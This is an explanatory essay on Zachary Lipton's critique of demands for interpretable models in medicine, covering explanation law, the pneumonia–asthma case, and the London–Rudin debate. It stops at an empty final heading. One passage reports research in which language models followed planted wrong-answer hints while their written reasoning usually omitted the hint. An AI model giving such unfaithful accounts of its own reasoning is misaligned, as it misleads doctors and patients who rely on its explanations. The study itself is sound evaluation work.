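# Zachary Lipton's "The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!" and the demand for interpretable models in medicine

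## What Lipton's paper argues

*The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!* (2017) is a short paper by Zachary Lipton on interpretable machine learning, which tries to make models' predictions understandable to people. It opens with a speech by an invented researcher who is working with doctors to predict which patients will die, recognize cancer in scans and spot diagnoses in health records. The researcher complains that even when a model gives the right answer, nobody can just tell a doctor that a neural network detected cancer: "The doctor just won't accept that!" Doctors want to know why the network made its prediction, the researcher says, so they need interpretable models. Lipton labels the speech "Prototypical call to arms" and argues in the rest of the paper that a research field cannot be based on this kind of appeal.

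Lipton wrote the paper for *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), a one-day symposium in Long Beach, California, at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS. The paper lists his affiliations as Carnegie Mellon University and Amazon AI. He finished a doctorate in computer science at the University of California, San Diego, in 2017, according to his Carnegie Mellon profile.

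A model that predicts a hospital patient's risk of death illustrates the key terms. *Prospective and External Evaluation of a Machine Learning Model* (2020) reports that about 2% of patients who enter US hospitals die during their stay, and a hospital that knew early who was in danger might make better decisions. To build such a model by supervised learning, engineers collect the records of past patients and whether each one survived. A program adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions match those outcomes as closely as possible, and the hospital then applies the model to patients whose outcome nobody knows yet. A black box is a model whose route from input to output people cannot follow, even if its predictions are accurate. For example, a doctor might see that age, blood pressure and lab values go in and a risk of 31% comes out, but not how the model produced that figure.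 Interpretability is a loose word for several different ways in which people might understand a model, and its looseness is a large part of Lipton's complaint. The stakeholders are those who use the model's output, are affected by it or answer for it, which here means the doctor, the patient, the hospital and the regulator.

### The argument, step by step

Lipton does not number his premises. In order, they run roughly as follows:

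1. Unease about such models in sensitive decisions is well founded.
2. A report that somebody will refuse a model does not say what that person wants instead.
3. Papers call models interpretable without defining the word or naming the purpose.
4. Some demands are beyond any supervised model.
5. So researchers must first find out what stakeholders want, whether it is reasonable and whether it is feasible, and must bring them into the discussion.

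Lipton supports the claim that the unease is well founded by asking, rhetorically, how software that does not know what a loan is can decide who qualifies for one. His paper from the year before, *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), gives better support. It retells a case from Rich Caruana and colleagues, whose model predicted a lower risk of dying from pneumonia for patients who also had asthma. The prediction was correct in the data because hospitals had treated the asthma patients more aggressively, and fewer of them died. But a hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have taken away the treatment that had lowered their risk.

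Recent tests point the same way. *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions* (2025) tested several models on constructed patients in severe or worsening condition. The models that predict death in hospital failed to recognize 66% of the injuries. Virginia Tech's own announcement, *Machine learning models fail to detect key health deteriorations* (2025), reported this as 66% of critical injuries in hospitals going unnoticed, which constructed cases can't show. The result still gives doctors a reason to be wary.

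It does not follow that opacity is the culprit. Lipton warns that people blame neural networks for faults that all supervised learning shares. A linear model, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds the results, cannot tell an essential correlation from a spurious one either. (A doctor who read through its weights might at least notice that the one for asthma looked odd, which is a point in favour of interpretability that Lipton does not take up here.)

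Even if a doctor does turn down the risk-of-death model, that does not by itself justify research into interpretable models. Perhaps the doctor wants proof that the model works on this hospital's patients, wants to see which findings drove the score, or does not want to be blamed for a machine's mistake. These concerns call for quite different work, and only the second calls for anything like an explanation. A defender of the speech could reply that the invented researcher does say what doctors want, which is to know why. Lipton would answer that people confuse asking *how* a model decides with asking *why*, and that the researcher treats "why", "an explanation" and "interpretable models" as the same thing.

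That argument rests on logic and needs no survey, but Lipton's accompanying charge that few researchers "have bothered to ask" what doctors want does need one. He doesn't say how many have asked, and he has no interviews, questionnaire or other data on doctors, not even one real doctor's opinion. His charge is an informed insider's impression and could be right, but the paper gives readers no way to check it.

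Lipton supports his premise about the word "interpretable" better than his remark about doctors, because readers can check the papers he cites. He reports that some papers use the word for simple models, some for models whose every parameter has an intuitive meaning, and some for models that come with an explanation after the fact. Sometimes the only evidence offered is an attractive picture. In the 2016 paper, he cites specific examples and finds that researchers' motives vary as much as their methods, with some seeking trust and others seeking causes. He doesn't count in either paper how many publications define the term.

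Lipton uses the loan example to argue that some demands cannot be met. A lender trains a model on past borrowers. Each borrower's record has numbers, such as the debt ratio and the count of late payments, and a label, which is 1 if the person repaid and 0 if not. Training adjusts the model to reduce its errors on those labels. The model learns only to link patterns in the numbers to the label, and training would work the same way if the label stood for rain. A stakeholder then insists that whoever decides on loans must understand what a loan is and what it means to pay one off, and wants an explanation as evidence of that understanding. An explanation technique can report in fluent sentences which numbers moved the score, but it cannot show an understanding that the model does not have. Lipton therefore concludes that "no conceivable interpretation technique could salvage a supervised learning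 model" in the face of that demand.

Other demands are easier to meet. The weights of a simple scoring model can show an applicant which figures counted against her. But the model captures only associations, so it cannot show what she should change to become a safer borrower. The 2016 paper gives the example of people who improve their debt ratio by requesting higher credit limits while spending as before, which raises their score without changing their ability to repay.

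This premise is a conceptual claim about what follows if stakeholders demand understanding, and Lipton gives no evidence that any of them do. The example is also dated, because a 2026 language model can competently explain what a loan is, and people disagree about whether that amounts to understanding. For a scoring model built only from a table of repayments, the point holds as well as it did in 2017.

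If these premises are right, a field that builds interpretable models before asking what they are for is working in the wrong order. In Lipton's phrase, it has "a surfeit of hammers, and no agreed-upon nails". The conclusion seems sound for research justified by the demands of doctors or borrowers, but weaker for research that already has another purpose. NIPS's *Interpretable Machine Learning* page, which announced the symposium, listed other reasons to look inside models, such as learning what drives crime from a model that predicts it, or understanding the rare but serious mistakes of self-driving cars.

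### What the paper does not claim

Lipton's argument is about what researchers may infer from doctors' refusal to accept black-box models. Although the title may suggest otherwise, he does not predict that doctors will come to accept them, and his argument would hold even if they never did. He also criticizes detractors of interpretability research, including those who object that humans cannot explain their own decisions either, and he wants the research to continue with better definitions. The argument that medicine already accepts treatments nobody can explain is not in the paper; the philosopher Alex John London made it in 2019.

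Lipton returned to the phrase, more harshly, when he spoke to the journalist Jeremy Kahn for *What's wrong with "explainable A.I."* (2022). He said that most explainable AI at the time was nonsense, and that many radiologists had asked him for help with systems whose explanations made no sense. Vendors sold explanations, he said, on the grounds that doctors won't trust a model without one, "But maybe they shouldn't trust it." He was criticizing the products of that time and siding with the doctors.

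### Machine learning, law and the right to explanation

Lipton attributes part of the problem to machine-learning researchers working in isolation from other fields. This isolation does little harm in some areas. An engineer can build a classifier for ripe and unripe fruit without knowing much about the produce industry, because both sides agree on what the classifier should do. People don't agree in this way about interpretability. In what Lipton calls his "subjective experience", people in policy took a much broader view of it than his own colleagues did. He mentions a workshop at NYU Law that brought together policy experts, machine-learning scientists, and people from medicine, journalism, policing and lending.

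His main example is the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the "right to explanation" that many people read into it. Legal scholars were still debating whether the right existed, and Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi had published an article arguing that it did not. Lipton complains that machine-learning papers mentioned the law in passing and cited only one article, by Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman, which had presented the material to a machine-learning audience. He again gives no figures. His paper also misnames the regulation as the General Data *Privacy* Regulation.

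The EU's Court of Justice has since answered much of the legal question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile operator in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her credit standing as insufficient. The firm told her little more than that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. The Vienna court that handled the dispute saw clear signs that the firm's information contradicted the facts, since according to that information her credit standing was very good. The Court of Justice held that the GDPR gives people in her position "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of the result it produced.

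The judges reasoned that the GDPR requires an explanation so that people can contest a decision a machine has made about them, which they cannot do properly without understanding the reasons for it. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. According to the Court of Justice's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how, even if the system is complex. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result could be enough. A company that claims trade secrets must give the material to a court or supervisory authority, which weighs the interests on both sides.

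Lipton had asked for something close to this in 2016. He wrote that an explanation under the European rules would be useful only if it made claims that a person could show to be false, and if it gave her a way to change the decision once she had. He also wondered how anyone would tell a correct explanation from one that merely appeased. The Austrian customer ran into that problem. The Court settled the purpose of the explanation before its form, and Lipton urges researchers to work in the same order.

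The ruling has a narrower reach in medicine. The right belongs to the person the decision affects, so a doctor cannot invoke it to question a hospital's software. It also covers only decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. A doctor who looks at a risk score and then chooses a treatment will usually fall outside it. But in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the same court treated a score as an automated decision in itself where the recipient draws strongly on it. A hospital that followed its risk scores almost mechanically might come under that rule. The regulation may also change. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) sets out a negotiating position of 21 October 2026 on simpler data-protection rules, but this position is not yet law.

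### Position papers

Lipton's last complaint is that researchers advance their careers through technical work, while technical machine-learning conferences "do not frequently publish position papers", which argue for a view about what the field should do. A conference is therefore more likely to publish an algorithm that its inventors call interpretable than a paper examining what that claim means.

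Later events support Lipton's claim as of 2017. ICML, another leading conference, first invited position papers for its 2024 meeting. Kiri Wagstaff (2023), who had sat with Lipton on the symposium's panel in 2017, described the track as new in the *ICML 2024 Call for Position Papers*. NeurIPS followed a year later. Its first track received nearly 700 submissions, and NeurIPS (2025) fully considered 496 and accepted 40 of those, or about 8%. Both conferences kept their tracks in 2026, when NeurIPS (2026) still called position papers relatively new to the field.

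The remark is therefore out of date. ICML's *2026 position papers* include one on Lipton's own subject, interpretability in medicine, in which Divya Sharma and colleagues simulate a committee of AI agents that selects patients for liver transplants. They ask for explanations of individual cases and say what the explanations are for. The simulated agents disadvantaged patients by sex, ethnicity and socioeconomic status, and the lack of such explanations made the problem worse. Lipton's narrower complaint, that conferences publish claims more readily than examinations of those claims, is less dated. *Position: Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (2025) argues that the conferences still have no robust process for correcting mistakes in the papers they have accepted.

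## What "interpretable" can mean

The short paper relies on distinctions from *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, which Lipton presented at a workshop in 2016, revised in 2017 and published again in *Communications of the ACM* in 2018. Lipton begins there with how engineers test a model. They hold back some past cases, have the model predict the outcomes, and score it only by comparing its predictions with what happened. A hospital that still asks for an interpretation of a model with an excellent score presumably cares about something the score leaves out.

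Lipton argues that people ask for interpretations when accuracy on test cases doesn't reflect the real consequences of using the model. Some goals are hard to put into a formula. An employer wants a hiring program to be ethical and lawful as well as good at picking productive staff, but nobody knows how to write a function that measures ethics. In other cases, people will use the model in conditions that the test data don't represent.

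### Five goals

Lipton finds five goals, or desiderata, for interpretability in the research literature. One is trust, which can mean several things. If it means confidence that a model predicts well, a good test record is enough and an interpretation adds nothing. It may mean only that a doctor feels more at ease with a model she understands. Or it may mean willingness to hand over control, and then it matters which cases the model gets wrong. Suppose a model and a radiologist each miss five tumours in a hundred. If they miss the same five, the hospital loses nothing by relying on the model. If the model misses tumours that any radiologist would see, somebody has to keep checking it.

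People who want causality hope to learn from a model what causes an illness. A simple model may reveal a strong association between smoking and lung cancer, or between thalidomide and birth defects. But an unobserved factor can also produce an association, so the model can only suggest a hypothesis for scientists to test. Transferability means that a model keeps working when conditions change, such as when another hospital with different patients adopts it.

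Informativeness means getting more from a model than its prediction. Lipton gives the example of a student who asks her adviser where to submit a paper and hears only the name of a conference. Even if the advice is good, she can't combine the adviser's knowledge with her own. A diagnostic model that also shows a doctor similar past patients gives her information she can combine with what she knows. The last goal is fair and ethical decisions. A hospital may want to know whether a model rates equally sick patients differently because of their race, and the model's overall accuracy will not show this.

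A single interpretation may not serve all five goals. For example, seeing similar patients might help the doctor with her diagnosis without giving her any information about causes or fairness.

### Transparency and post-hoc explanation

Lipton divides the proposed methods into two families. Transparency means understanding how the model itself works, and he distinguishes three kinds:

- Simulatability: a person can take the inputs and the model's numbers and work through the whole calculation in reasonable time. A doctor can do this with a risk score that adds up five items, but not with one that adds up five thousand.
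- Decomposability: each input, number and step has an intuitive meaning. One branch of a decision tree might cover all patients with a diastolic blood pressure over 150.
- Algorithmic transparency: people understand the training procedure. For a linear model, mathematicians can prove that training will settle on a single solution. They have no such guarantee for deep neural networks, which pass their inputs through many layers of calculation.

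A post-hoc explanation accounts for a prediction after the model has made it, and need not show how the model reached it. Lipton lists four kinds. A text explanation gives reasons in words, such as high sugar intake for a prediction of diabetes. A visualization is a picture of what the model has learned, such as a map that places patients close together if the model treats them alike. A local explanation covers a single prediction. For example, a saliency map highlights the parts of a scan where a change would most affect the output. Explanation by example points to similar cases, such as earlier tumours that the model treats as similar to the current one.

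A linear model, a deep neural network that predicts risk, and a doctor do very differently on these tests:

| Sense of "interpretable" | Linear model | Deep neural network | Doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulatability | Yes, with few inputs | No, unless it is tiny | No |
| Decomposability | Yes, if the inputs have a clear meaning | Often for the inputs, not for the inner parts | No |
| Algorithmic transparency | Yes | No | No |
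| Post-hoc explanation | With an added technique | With an added technique | Yes, in words |
| Account of causes in the world | No | No | Often, where medicine knows them |

In the short paper, Lipton asks whether a linear model is interpretable. He finds that it is simple and that added techniques might explain its predictions, but that it doesn't show what in the world those predictions depend on. For a human being, he writes, "the answers are nearly opposite." Every speaker at the symposium could explain why they had submitted a paper and how they expected this to lead to a trip to California, because they knew how conferences work, but none of them could have described the process in their brains. The same is true of a doctor explaining a diagnosis to a colleague. An engineer who answers doctors' demand for explanations with a linear model has therefore supplied something quite unlike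 what doctors give each other.

The linear model's advantage over the neural network is also smaller than the table may suggest. To match a network's accuracy, a linear model often needs heavily processed inputs whose meaning is no longer obvious, and the model then loses decomposability.

### When a readable weight misleads

A model can be fully transparent and still mislead its readers. Lipton notes that a linear model's weight for flu vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also has inputs such as old age. Some invented numbers show how this can happen:

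| | Vaccinated | Caught flu | Unvaccinated | Caught flu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old people | 800 | 80 (10%) | 200 | 40 (20%) |
| Young people | 200 | 2 (1%) | 800 | 16 (2%) |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 82 (8.2%) | 1,000 | 56 (5.6%) |

Vaccination halves the risk of flu in each age group. But most vaccinated people are old, and old people catch flu more often, so the vaccinated as a whole catch it at a higher rate than the unvaccinated. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

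Suppose an engineer fits a linear model to these 2,000 people with vaccination as the only input. The model starts from a risk of 5.6% and adds 2.6 percentage points for anyone vaccinated. This is easy to calculate by hand, and a reader might well conclude that the vaccine causes flu. If the engineer adds age as an input and refits the model, the weight for vaccination becomes minus 5.5 points, the average of a 10-point drop among the old and a 1-point drop among the young. The first model's predictions are still correct if we know only whether someone is vaccinated, since vaccinated people are more likely to catch flu overall, but it is a mistake to read its weight as the effect of the vaccine.

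Lipton had described a similar problem in *The Myth of Model Interpretability*, a post on KDnuggets. We would expect a model that diagnoses diabetes to give sugar intake a positive weight and exercise a negative one. But if the model also uses the patient's blood glucose, a much better predictor, it shifts weight to that, and the remaining weights may no longer match our intuition.

### The pneumonia and asthma case

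The pneumonia study that Lipton cites had the same problem with real patients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a large research project from the mid-1990s that tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one set of patients they scored 0.86 on a measure called AUC, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 means that the model ranks every patient who died above every patient who survived. Logistic regression, a linear model that converts its total into a probability, scored 0.77.

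The team was also trying a less accurate program that learned readable rules. One of its rules was the pattern that Lipton retells, that patients with asthma had a lower risk of death. According to Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the team asked the project's doctors, who considered asthma a serious risk factor but thought the pattern was probably real. Hospitals often sent these patients straight to intensive care, and people with asthma probably also notice breathing trouble and seek care sooner.

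If a hospital had used the prediction for triage, the sorting of patients by urgency, it might have sent people with asthma home. Testing the model on held-back patients would not have exposed the problem, because those with asthma had received the same intensive care and had survived as the model predicted.

The researchers were sure that the neural networks had learned the asthma pattern too, although they couldn't look inside to check. They knew several ways to fix this, such as retraining the networks without asthmatic patients, but they were more worried that they didn't know what else might need fixing. Perhaps pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, and the networks had learned to rate them as low-risk. The team therefore went ahead with logistic regression, in which they could simply change the weight for asthma.

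Caruana and colleagues later returned to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients, and built a more flexible model that people could still read. It has a graph for each of 46 inputs, such as age or temperature, and for each of ten pairs of inputs. A patient's score *s* is the sum of a baseline and one value from each graph. The model converts *s* into a probability of death with the formula *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)), so each extra point multiplies the odds of dying by about 2.7. The model's AUC was 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression on the same patients, and Caruana says it was as accurate as the best of the old neural networks.

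The asthma pattern turned up again, and the graphs showed others that the original project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk of death. The researchers suspected that these patients too had received earlier and more aggressive care, but had not confirmed it. An expert could delete such a graph or redraw it by hand.

In 2019, Alex John London argued that the model was right about asthma if the question is who is most likely to die under standard care. A hospital could even use such predictions to find patients who need more than standard care. Who would die *without* standard care is a different, causal question, and it could not be answered from the records because they lacked details of who had received which treatment. London does not think the case shows a need for interpretability. He recommends testing a model for one specific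 task and using it only for that task.

Caruana had made much of this argument in February 2017. He wrote that the asthma pattern was not necessarily right or wrong, because an insurer predicting its costs would want it in the model and a hospital deciding whom to admit would not. But he drew the opposite lesson, that people must be able to see what a model has learned before they can judge whether it suits their purpose.

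London is right that correcting the weight for asthma does not make the model predict untreated risk, because treatment affected the other patients' outcomes as well. But the case favours Caruana on how to discover the problem. The team knew what it wanted to predict, and it found out by reading a rule that a model trained on this data would predict something else.

### Explanations that are plausible and false

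The asthma rule was part of the model, so the doctors were reading what the model computed. A post-hoc explanation is not guaranteed to show this. Lipton describes a system in which one model chose actions and another, trained on human players' explanations, explained those choices in words. Training rewarded the second model for sounding like the players, so its explanations may not match the first model's reasons for its choices.

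Lipton warns that developers who tune explanations to satisfy their audience may, intentionally or not, produce plausible but misleading ones. If a company keeps whichever explanations doctors rate as most convincing, it will collect good medical arguments without learning whether any of them had to do with the prediction. Lipton adds that people also give misleading explanations. Journalists and social scientists have shown that when colleges attributed admissions decisions to "leadership" or "originality", those reasons often disguised racial or gender discrimination.

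Such explanations lack faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what produced the prediction. Language models have made the problem more common because they readily supply fluent reasons with their medical answers. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each model gave an answer and up to five reasoning steps, and for each step it quoted the words in the question that the step relied on. The researchers then blanked out the words quoted for one step at a time and asked the question again. The answer changed only about 10% of the time.

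The other steps may still have affected the answer. If a fever, a cough and an X-ray all point to pneumonia, a model may use all three yet give the same answer when one is missing. Afolabi and colleagues acknowledge that removing one step at a time can underestimate how much the steps matter.

Their test with false hints is harder to dismiss. They added a line to each question naming a wrong option as the correct answer, and the models chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases. The models had answered about nine in ten questions correctly without the hint, so it must have caused most of these errors. Yet the explanations from ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint, and Claude's mentioned it only about half the time. A doctor reading an explanation that omitted the hint would have seen reasons for the answer without learning that the hint had produced it.

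Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reached a more favourable result by asking whether explanations help an observer predict what a model will do. In their experiment a language model reads a description of a patient, says whether the patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. Another model then guesses what the first will say about a similar patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers calculate

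gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If the guesses are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 85% with it, the explanation has removed a quarter of the errors, a gain of 25% (0.05/0.20). Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on seven datasets, three of them medical, and found gains of 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations helped more than those written by other models, even stronger ones. But 5% to 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five guessing models got the answer wrong. The explanations are therefore informative on average, but a doctor with one patient and one explanation cannot tell whether it is misleading.

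### A proposal for testing interpretability

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017), which appeared some months before Lipton's short paper, had already included a test of whether people can predict a model's output from its explanation. Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim shared Lipton's complaint that researchers lacked an agreed definition, and thought the field relied too much on "you'll know it when you see it". Their diagnosis is also similar to his, as they argue that people need explanations when the formal statement of a problem is incomplete. For example, engineers might tune a clinical system to control cholesterol and forget to ask whether patients will stick to the treatment. They argue that a system needs no explanation if its mistakes do little harm, or if long study and use have shown that it works.

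They propose three levels of testing. The most demanding, application-grounded evaluation, gives doctors their real task, such as diagnosing patients, and measures whether the explanation helps them do it better. They also recommend comparing the explanation with ones written by people. Doctors' time is expensive, so human-grounded evaluation uses simpler tasks that laypeople can do. Participants might predict the output from an explanation and an input, or say what would have to change for the model to give a different answer. Functionally grounded evaluation needs no participants. It measures a substitute for understanding, such as how few inputs a model uses, and is most suitable once experiments with people have shown that models of that kind are easier to understand.

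Doshi-Velez and Kim ask researchers to match the test to the claim. Researchers who claim that a method helps doctors diagnose pneumonia should test it with doctors, or at least with people doing a closely related task, and cannot offer a short list of rules as proof. This would address much of Lipton's complaint about papers that simply declare their models interpretable, because an experiment could show such a claim to be false. Researchers would still have to ask doctors which claims are worth testing.

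## Whether medicine already accepts what it cannot explain

Doshi-Velez and Kim allow that long use can excuse a system from explanation, which might suggest that medicine needs very little explanation. Opponents of strict interpretability requirements say that medicine already relies on things nobody can explain. They compare the machine to a doctor, whose brain nobody can inspect either, and to drugs such as lithium, which doctors prescribe without knowing how they work. An answer to one comparison may not answer the other.

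### The comparison with human reasoning

Lipton answers critics who argue that we trust people with every decision even though their decisions are not interpretable, so we should not ask more of machines. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) quotes Zerilli and colleagues, who add that people are often wrong about their own motives and make up reasons afterwards.

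Lipton replies that people plainly do explain their actions. They draw on what they know about how society and the physical world work, and that knowledge is at least part of what others want when they ask for an explanation. For example, a doctor who orders a scan for a patient with a swollen calf can say that the patient has just come off a long flight, that long flights make blood clots more likely, and that a clot can travel to the lungs. Lipton adds that it would be hard to find anyone who denies that people can explain themselves and "actually lives by this logic" by never asking anybody for a reason.

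The strength of this reply depends on why we want an explanation. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton had conceded that, for all we know, people decide by one process and explain by another. The doctor's account of the clot may then be unfaithful, just as a machine's may be. But a colleague can still check whether the calf is swollen and whether flying raises the risk. If both are true, the scan is a good idea however the doctor reached that judgment. Hatherley and colleagues would call this a justification, meaning the reasons a judgment is good, and would reserve "explanation" for an account of how someone reached it. Lipton's reply works for justifications. His remark about how people live shows that we value being given reasons, but we might keep asking for them even if the answers were often untrue.

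London cites *Mythos* and uses the same concession to argue against those who demand interpretable machines. He writes that doctors constantly judge how a patient's age or other illnesses will affect a treatment, and that these judgments go beyond the tested evidence and rest on associations colleagues can't inspect. Doctors' decisions and those of deep neural networks can both be explained post hoc, but neither are simulatable, so London sees no reason in either sense of interpretability to prefer a less accurate model. His argument leaves out the sense Lipton was defending, in which doctors, unlike models trained on records, can appeal to causes in the world. London answers that doctors often don't know the causes.

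### London's argument from medical practice

London contrasts medicine with structural engineering. Engineers can explain why a bridge will stand because they know the loads, the materials and how these interact. Medical knowledge of causes is much patchier. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilize mood for half a century although how it works is still uncertain. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, so researchers' theories are a poor guide to which treatments will work.

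Plausible theories have also harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations for breast cancer because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. It took a series of clinical trials to show that they were wrong. In another case, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer. They stopped the trial early because these participants were getting lung cancer and dying at higher rates than the control group.

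London infers that careful testing is often a better reason to trust a treatment than a theory of why it should work. The mastectomy case supports this better than aspirin does, because experts had an explanation and trials showed it was false. Aspirin shows only that doctors tolerate not knowing how a treatment works, and Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, fairly object that this may be a problem to solve rather than a model to follow.

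London's last step is to apply this to machine learning. Suppose 1,000 patients have a certain cancer, and a black box detects it in 900 of them while a simpler model detects it in 870. A hospital that chooses the simpler model leaves 30 more cancers undiagnosed. London therefore calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice", unless there is concrete assurance that other benefits to patients make up for the loss.

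London wants more than a good accuracy score before hospitals use a black box. He would restrict each model to specific tasks, much as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions. He also wants developers to test it on several datasets that reflect the variety of real patients and find out where its accuracy drops. Before doctors rely on it, a prospective trial, which follows patients from the time the model is introduced, should compare it with existing care and measure outcomes that matter to patients. Hospitals should then keep auditing it as circumstances change.

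Lipton comes closest to this in a short passage of *Mythos*. He warns that building transparent models to win doctors' trust in the short term might work against the longer-term goal of improving health care. Before giving up predictive power, he writes, developers should make sure the wish for transparency is justified and "isn't simply a concession to institutional biases against new methods". Like London, he expects anyone who sacrifices accuracy to have a good reason. But he says only that the two goals *might* clash, and he doesn't propose clinical trials as a substitute for understanding.

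### From one hospital to the next

Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, argues that London's comparison with drugs fails when a model moves to a new hospital. Researchers often assume that a drug will work about as well elsewhere if its trial included the relevant kinds of patients, though philosophers of science dispute how safe this assumption is. A model's accuracy may drop at another hospital in the same city because that hospital uses different cameras, labels its data differently or treats different patients. One model for detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes, outperformed expert ophthalmologists during development, but at a hospital in Thailand it could not grade many of the photographs because of poor lighting. Grote also cites models that diagnosed Covid-19 from chest X-rays with high accuracy. Many of these models relied on features such as text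 markers on the image or the position of the patient's shoulders.

London's conditions already cover some of this, since he asks for varied test data and continuing audits. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, review 34 publications on the dispute and largely side with him. They attribute poor performance in new places to the algorithm and its training data, and say that outsiders can detect the risk if developers are open about how they built the model. They add that a model can give a plausible explanation for a wrong answer.

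This is a good reply to the Thai example, because no explanation of the model's reasoning would have improved the lighting. It is less convincing for the Covid-19 models. Tests at other hospitals might have shown that the models' accuracy fell, but researchers had to examine what the models relied on to learn why. Even so, Grote's objection mostly means that London's position requires more testing. A hospital can often rely on a drug trial that others ran, but it has to check a model on its own patients and equipment, and check again when either changes.

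### An unknown mechanism and an unknown reason

Not knowing how a drug works is different from not knowing why a machine recommended it for a particular person. Chan (2023), in *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, calls the lithium comparison "inapt" for this reason. A doctor who prescribes lithium knows that her patient has unstable moods, that trials found the drug effective, and roughly who took part in them, so she can tell him why she recommends it. If a black box recommends a treatment, she may see an estimated chance of success, but not which facts about him strongly affected the recommendation.

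Chan argues that this makes care worse. A doctor who can explain an upsetting diagnosis may keep the patient from denying it, and there is evidence that patients whose doctors answer all their questions are more likely to stick to their treatment. Chan would allow black boxes for patients so ill that they have little to lose. For other patients, a doctor could use one only as a "co-pilot". She must be able to confirm the machine's suggestion herself, just as a writer can see that a spellchecker is right once it has flagged a word.

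Blackman and Veerapen answer that a doctor can compare her patient with the people in the model's training data, as she would with the participants in a drug trial. They point out that doctors already diagnose idiopathic illnesses, whose cause is unknown, and reach other diagnoses by ruling out the alternatives. If the doctor has other evidence, they say, she can weigh the model's output against it and explain her own decision. If she has none, she couldn't assess the model's explanation anyway.

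These answers only partly meet the objection. Comparing the patient with the training data shows whether the model is likely to work for people like him, but not why it gave him this result. A doctor who diagnoses by exclusion can list what she ruled out. An explanation might be useful even to a doctor with no other evidence, for instance if it shows that a high risk score came from a mistyped lab value. Chan is right that lithium isn't a precedent for unexplained diagnoses. London can give up that precedent and keep the rest of his argument, because a patient may still be better off with an accurate diagnosis that nobody can explain than with an explained one that is more often wrong. The lack of an explanation is then a drawback to weigh against the gain in accuracy.

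Cinà and colleagues argue that developers can both test a model and explain it, so they need not choose. They suggest using explanations to discard clinically implausible models before paying for a trial. London has no reason to object to explanations that don't reduce accuracy. But his mastectomy example shows a risk in screening models this way, because experts judge plausibility by their current theories, which may be wrong.

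### Whether accuracy requires a black box

London's example of a lethal choice depends on the simpler model being less accurate. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that simpler models must be less accurate. She says simple and complex methods often perform about equally well when the data consist of meaningful, well-organized inputs, such as age and lab results. In her work on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the methods differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Because the team could interpret its results, it found faults in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly. In medicine, Caruana's readable pneumonia model was as accurate as the best of the old neural networks.

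Rudin also rejects the compromise of keeping the black box and adding a second model to explain it. If the explanation matched the original perfectly, she argues, we could discard the original and use the explanation. Any other explanation must be wrong somewhere, and it may reach the same predictions for different reasons. Suppose a model predicts whether someone will be arrested again from age and criminal record, which are both correlated with race in the data. An explanation model could reproduce many of those predictions from race and attribute a man's high risk score to his being black, although the original model never used his race. According to Hatherley and colleagues, Rudin would ban black boxes from high-stakes decisions unless someone shows that no interpretable model is equally accurate.

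Blackman and Veerapen respond with a point about optimization. If *A* is the set of all possible models for a task and *E* is the set of explainable ones, then *E* is part of *A*, and so

best accuracy in *E* ≤ best accuracy in *A*.

A rule that allows only explainable models can therefore lower the best achievable accuracy or leave it unchanged, but it cannot raise it. This applies to the best models that could exist, while Rudin's claim is about existing models, which are the ones a hospital has to choose from. She accepts that deep learning has brought major gains with images, but she thinks developers can build some forms of interpretability into image models without losing accuracy.

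London could agree with much of this, since his argument gives no reason to reject a readable model that is just as accurate. He and Rudin differ mainly over who has to prove their case. Rudin thinks it is anyone who wants to use a black box, and London thinks it is anyone who wants to give up accuracy. Rudin's rule seems reasonable for predictions from lab values and medical histories, where a team can easily try a readable model first. For scans, searching for an equally good readable model could take years, and patients would go without the better black box in the meantime.

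### Whether doctors' preferences matter

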